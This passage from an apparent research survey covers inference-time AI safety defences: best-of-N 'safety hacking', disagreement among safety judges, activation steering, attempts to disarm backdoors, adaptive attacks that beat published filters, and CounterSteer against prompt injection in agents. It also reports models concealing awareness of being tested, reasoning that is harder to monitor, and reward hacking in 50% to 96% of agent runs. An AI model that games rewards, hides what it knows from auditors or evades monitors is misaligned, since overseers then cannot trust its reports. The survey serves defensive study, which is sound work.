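With a = 0.001 and b = 0.01, the formula gives at least a 57% chance of safety hacking for 100 candidates and 60% for 500. The guaranteed minimum barely rises because a larger pool is also more likely to include a high-scoring safe answer. Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking becomes certain as N grows if unsafe answers keep appearing in the pool at ever higher scores while safe ones become too rare to appear at those scores. This can happen even when both scorers are very accurate on average, because a low average error doesn't rule out large errors on the few answers with the highest scores.

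In a simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The unsafe answers were worse on average than the safe ones, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large as on safe answers. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Picking at random among the accepted answers kept this share near its starting level, so the increase came from ranking by reward.

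The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the answers, a reward model called Beaver ranked the rest, and the HarmBench classifier was used to determine which answers were unsafe. The share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With the same candidates and filter decisions, the share fell to 6.8% when another reward model, Skywork, replaced Beaver.

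An unsafe answer can be selected because no safe answer passed the filter or because it scored higher than the safe ones. With 256 candidates, the first case accounted for 1.6% of selections under both reward models, while the second accounted for 11.7% under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork. The totals therefore differed because the two reward models ranked the same answers differently. A reward model that gives higher scores to detailed answers could cause this kind of problem by scoring harmful instructions above a refusal. Zhang and colleagues designed STAIR's reward to avoid this.

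The experiment supports the mechanism but not the prediction that failure is nearly certain at ordinary values of N. Even with 256 candidates, unsafe selections rose by less than half with Beaver and fell with Skywork. The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes, so some answers it labeled unsafe may have been harmless. The Skywork result may not hold for larger pools, because very high-scoring unsafe answers may be too rare to appear among 256 candidates.

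### What limiting concentration can repair

One remedy is to stop the system from concentrating its choices on the few highest-scoring answers. Wachi and colleagues measure concentration by comparing the system's choices with a random choice among accepted answers:

C = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the system returns answer *y*, and π₀(y) is its probability under random choice. Random choice gives C = 1, while always taking the top scorer of 100 accepted answers gives about 50. If κ is the share of accepted answers that are unsafe, the probability of returning an unsafe one is at most

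κ + √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ))

With κ = 1%, the limit is 8% when C = 1.5 and 21% when C = 5. These limits are loose, but they do not grow with the number of candidates as long as C stays fixed.

Constrained pessimistic sampling keeps C fixed in two ways. It caps very high and very low rewards, so a single extreme score cannot dominate. It then samples an accepted answer with probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds a cutoff, instead of always taking the one with the highest reward. In the simulation, this prevented most of the increase in unsafe selections. With Beaver, it kept the rate of unsafe selections closer to that of random choice.

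Limiting concentration cannot remove unsafe answers that the filter has accepted. If 9% of accepted answers are unsafe, a system that chooses among them at random will return an unsafe one 9% of the time. Only a better filter can lower that starting rate. The method also cannot correct a reward model that scores unsafe answers higher, although it limits the damage. When the reward model scores safe answers higher, spreading the choices can increase the rate of unsafe answers. With Skywork and 256 candidates, constrained pessimistic sampling returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest-scoring answer.

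The theorem about growing N also assumes that the model samples complete candidates independently, so it does not cover beam search, Monte Carlo tree search or methods in which the model revises its answer in response to a score. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such methods could amplify the filter's errors more, because they repeatedly steer the text towards high scores, but they have not shown this. Value filtering mostly avoids ranking because it accepts the first token that passes, but hundreds of decisions by the same classifier could still favour text that it misjudges. An operator can check any of these systems for the problem by having a separate judge rate the selected answers at several search sizes, including the size used in deployment.

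## How the interventions are tested, what they cost and where they are used

A separate judge can reveal safety hacking only if its own labels are right, but judges often disagree with people and with one another.

### Disagreement between safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four common judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, with human labels. It used answers from five kinds of attack on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People rated 6,642 of these answers for harm on a five-point scale. The judges did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On unmodified harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model.

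These figures probably understate how well judges do on an ordinary test, because people rated only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that are easy to label. But an attack success rate counts flagged answers, and most of those in this test seem to have been false alarms. The paper reports that people considered 1,437 answers harmful, which is 22% of the total, but prints the share as 78%. The correct figure must be 22%, because the paper also reports that ratings became rarer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), which would be impossible if 78% of the answers had ratings of 3 or more.

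False alarms matter most when an attack makes many attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers, 500 attempts at one request have a 92% chance of producing at least one false success (1 − 0.995^500) when every answer is safe. One attack in the study, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate in one comparison but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful.

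Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on answers that all the other judges had mislabelled.

Some disagreement is about what "safe" means. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same answers from GPT-4o-mini. Some answers gave advice or decisions on matters such as credit and hiring, and others responded to requests about topics such as violence and crime. The table shows the judges' agreement on the English answers as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance would produce.

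| Question to the judges | Type of request | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | advice and decisions | 74% | −0.04 |
| Is the answer safe? | violence and crime | 92% | 0.60 |
| Did the model refuse? | violence and crime | 95% | 0.90 |

The raw agreement of 74% is about what two judges would reach by chance if each called a random 85% of answers safe. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it. The judges agreed much more often on whether the model had refused. Counting refusals is therefore more reproducible, but it misses answers like the one that said it would not write a scam email and then included one.

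Different judges can also make the same model look more or less safe. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of jailbreaks spread over several messages, Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge raised fewer false alarms but agreed poorly with people on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that replacing Llama Guard 3 with GPT-4o changed the classification of three of 11 test conditions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges on individual answers, so it reports results under several judges.

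Judge error can hide an improvement as well as create one. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of safe ones. If steering cuts the true harmful rate from 40% to 10%, the measured rate falls from 42% to 18%, so a 75% reduction looks like 57%. Differences of a few points between papers that use different judges therefore mean very little. Judge error alone is unlikely to explain large reductions, such as those from MoRAS and SafeThink, but the exact size of those reductions is uncertain.

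### Test choices that change the result

Strong steering can make a model write nonsense, which most judges count as safe. The strongest setting that Cao and colleagues tried would look perfect if attack success rate were the only measure. Russinovich (2026) guards against a similar error in *CounterSteer*, a steering defence for agents, by requiring that the defended model fail to act no more often than the undefended one. Researchers testing chat models could count harmful, safe but coherent, and incoherent answers separately.

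Results also tend to look better when developers tune a method on prompts like those in the test. This may have improved the results for both SafeThink and activation capping. Separating training and test prompts only partly solves this problem if both come from the same dataset, because a vector can pick up that dataset's style. A stronger check is to add prompts from new sources, as *Chain of Risk* did for reasoning traces.

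Methods also need to be fitted on the same examples for a fair comparison, so *PatchBench* uses the same malicious prompts to fit conditional steering and AlphaSteer, a null-space method.

Multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to longer answers. If a steered model had a 1% chance of going off track at each token, it would still choose the right letter almost as often as before, but only about 5% of its 300-token answers would stay on track (0.99^300).

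In *Ghost Hunt*, a blog post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues describe trying to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The researchers were concerned that a backdoor would be hard to notice in an "abliterated" model, which someone has altered to remove the refusal direction, because its weights already differ from the original's. The model-sharing site Hugging Face has more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names.

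In one study, researchers first tried a steering direction based on six questions from an earlier Anthropic post about detecting backdoored models. It worked no better than random directions, and no single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor would not normally know its trigger. Steering therefore seems a poor way to disarm an unknown backdoor, at least in small models. The researchers also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

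This matters for other steering studies because many measure side effects with multiple-choice questions. Siu and colleagues' benchmark scores reasoning, stereotyping and common misconceptions by searching the output for the correct option, though it uses judge models to rate written answers for other behaviours. Conversely, a test of writing quality alone would have missed the drop in MMLU accuracy in Herbster and colleagues' steered Llama.

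### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is one prepared in advance, usually against other models. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and keeps changing the attack until it succeeds. Fixed attacks take little effort to run and make results easy to compare, but they mainly show that a defence stops attacks people already know about.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The researchers, several of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Against two prompt-based defences, success rates rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with adaptive ones. Against four filter models, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the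 time on three and 71% of the time on the fourth. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge error does not explain the results.

On a subset of the tests, an automated search for attacks succeeded in 69% of cases, while participants in a competition with more than 500 people collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

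The 12 defences did not include activation steering or step-by-step verifiers, so the results are a reason for caution about these methods but don't show how well they work. Of the methods described earlier, NullSteer was tested on images optimised with the defence in place, which weakened it somewhat. OpenAI tested longer reasoning against an automated attacker and 40 people, with mixed results. The results for SafeThink, TS-Guard and StepGuard come from benchmark attacks that were not designed to beat them, so they don't show how these verifiers would do against an adaptive attacker.

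CounterSteer has had a more demanding test than the other steering methods. It protects agents against prompt injection by weakening a direction that makes a model treat text as an instruction. To find the direction, Russinovich compares cases in which the model follows an injected instruction with cases in which it resists. The direction passes the test only if subtracting it makes the model follow fewer injections and adding it makes the model follow more. One model already followed every injection, so it could not show an increase.

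While the model reads the output of a tool, before it writes anything, the code changes every token's activation to

h' = |h| (h − ασd̂) / |h − ασd̂|

Here d̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, σ is the usual spread of activations along it, and α sets the strength. The formula subtracts ασd̂ from the activation h and then rescales the result to h's original length. For example, if h = (3, 4), d̂ = (1, 0) and ασ = 3, subtraction gives (0, 4) and rescaling gives (0, 5). The edit applies to all tool output, so there is no detector for an attacker to fool.

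On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, CounterSteer cut the attack success rate across five models from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. An adaptive attacker succeeded more often, but CounterSteer still cut its success rate from 67% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73% to 18.8% on Qwen3-30B. Against the same attacker, the best filter that preserved the agent's usefulness gave almost no protection.

Two stronger-looking results deserve less weight. An attacker who had the exact vector and used an optimiser succeeded in at most two of 52 cases, but Nasr and colleagues consider this type of optimiser unreliable on language models. None of 2,052 human-written attacks from an earlier competition succeeded, but their writers were not trying to beat CounterSteer. The defence was weaker when an attacker changed only a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of a message, resisting 13 of 18 attempts. The adaptive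 results come from the defence's own developer, so outside testers might find more weaknesses.

### What each method costs

Each generated token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4.8 trillion operations (4.8 TFLOP) for a 300-token answer. The table gives estimates of what each type of intervention adds. The estimates assume activations with 4,096 entries, two bytes per number, a verifier as large as the model and a check every 30 tokens, and they exclude the prompt.

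| Method | Extra computation | Extra memory | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added at one layer | about 0.000001 TFLOP | 8 KB | model's activations |
| Verifier that reads each token once | 4.8 TFLOP | 16 GB | running generation |
| Verifier that rereads everything at each check | 26 TFLOP | 16 GB | running generation |
| Best-of-16 with one score per answer | 149 TFLOP | about 17 GB | text only |

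These numbers do not directly determine waiting time. A verifier can process many tokens at once, while a model generates them one at a time. Running the 16 candidates in parallel can also shorten the wait, but it leaves less capacity for other users. Using a smaller verifier would reduce the computation and memory needed for verification in proportion to the verifier's size.

Most measurements show that adding a vector barely slows the model. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) found negligible delay on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found increases of 0% to 3% on diffusion models. But *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) measured about 15 milliseconds per token with steering and 10 without it, which would lengthen a 300-token answer from 3 seconds to 4.5. Adding a vector takes far too little computation to explain this,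 so the delay probably comes from the software that interrupts the model to make the edit. The gap widened as the batch size, the number of requests processed together, rose from one to 16. The delay is therefore worth measuring on the real serving system. The same paper proposes editing the model's stored attention data once instead, which added almost no delay.

More elaborate steering takes more time or memory. In *Steering Without Breaking*, sparse autoencoders added 5% to 51% to generation time. With the sizes used for LLaDA (4,096 activation entries and 16,384 features at each of four layers), they would also need about 1 GB of memory. *Beyond Steering Vector* proposes a trained module that recomputes the edit at every token, with an expected overhead of 18% to 30% even after optimisation. *SteerVLM* (2025), a steering module for LLaVA-1.5-7B, is slower than prompting mainly because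 it runs the model an extra time to record the unsteered activations. ShiftDC and MoRAS must also describe each image before steering.

The delay a verifier adds depends heavily on how often it runs. SafeThink added 0.11 to 0.64 seconds per query, while StepGuard needed about 0.6 seconds for each action it checked. Best-of-N is hard to justify for ordinary traffic because most requests are harmless and the system discards all but one of the answers it generates. Generating extra candidates only after an alarm would reduce the average computation per request, but the system would miss anything the alarm missed.

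Steering takes more work to set up than its running time suggests, because each new model needs its own vector, layers and strength. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports about 15 minutes of preparation for its method, with no more GPU memory than ordinary generation. Preparing CounterSteer for Llama-3.1-8B took a day, including testing whether the direction worked. CounterSteer edits layers 12, 16 and 20 in gpt-oss-20b but 8, 20 and 32 in Qwen3-30B, and its strengths are not comparable between models. A verifier that reads text is easier to move to another model, but the operator still has to check its threshold. Saffron-1's scorer is harder to move because it is tied to one vocabulary.

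Batching also affects whether a steered answer is repeatable. *Neuron Persona Library* reports that about a third of Qwen3-8B's replies under strong steering changed when only the batch changed, even though the model always chose the most probable token. The likely reason is that rounding differs slightly between batches, which can change the chosen token when two are almost equally probable. Of 580 replies with a clear persona that were repeated in three batch arrangements, 536 reproduced. The steering was unusually strong, but operators should still run safety tests with the batch sizes that the deployed system will use.

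### What AI companies say they use

Of these methods, output checking has the best-documented use in deployed systems. Mazeika and colleagues described filtering as the most widely used defence in production in 2024. The filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated include Model Armor, a proprietary Google service that screens text for other applications.

There is much less public evidence that steering is in use. Goodfire has offered steering of an open-weight Llama model through a public interface, which Korznikov and colleagues used in their tests. Anthropic's undated *Interpretability info sheet* presents steering as something the company "might be able to develop" to give businesses more control over outputs. Much of the steering research associated with Anthropic, including the work on the assistant axis and Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons, used open-weight models. Laboratories do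 not publish every detail of how they run their models, so this evidence does not show whether any major laboratory steers the models it sells.

Anthropic has examined models before release with methods that read or change their activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary text. Using it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found cases in which the model seemed to believe that it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic also steered a Claude 4.5 model to suppress this kind of awareness as part of evaluating it. Neither example is evidence that these methods run as a safeguard while customers use the model.

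Classifiers that read activations may be closer to deployment than steering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that improving, evaluating and deploying these monitors has become more urgent for Anthropic. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, verifiers that read the trace will have less to check. But the update is a statement of priorities, not evidence that activation monitors already protect users.

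Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) makes a commercial case for activation classifiers. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models on three agent benchmarks. Its classifiers also caught cases that a language model reading the reasoning trace missed. The company says that using a second language model as a judge is slow and "prohibitively expensive" at this scale. Goodfire has an interest in that conclusion because it sells interpretability tools. The cost argument is still sound, since a simple classifier can reuse activations that the model has already computed. The results show that the classifiers can detect reward hacking in open models, but they don't show that a laboratory relies on them in a product.
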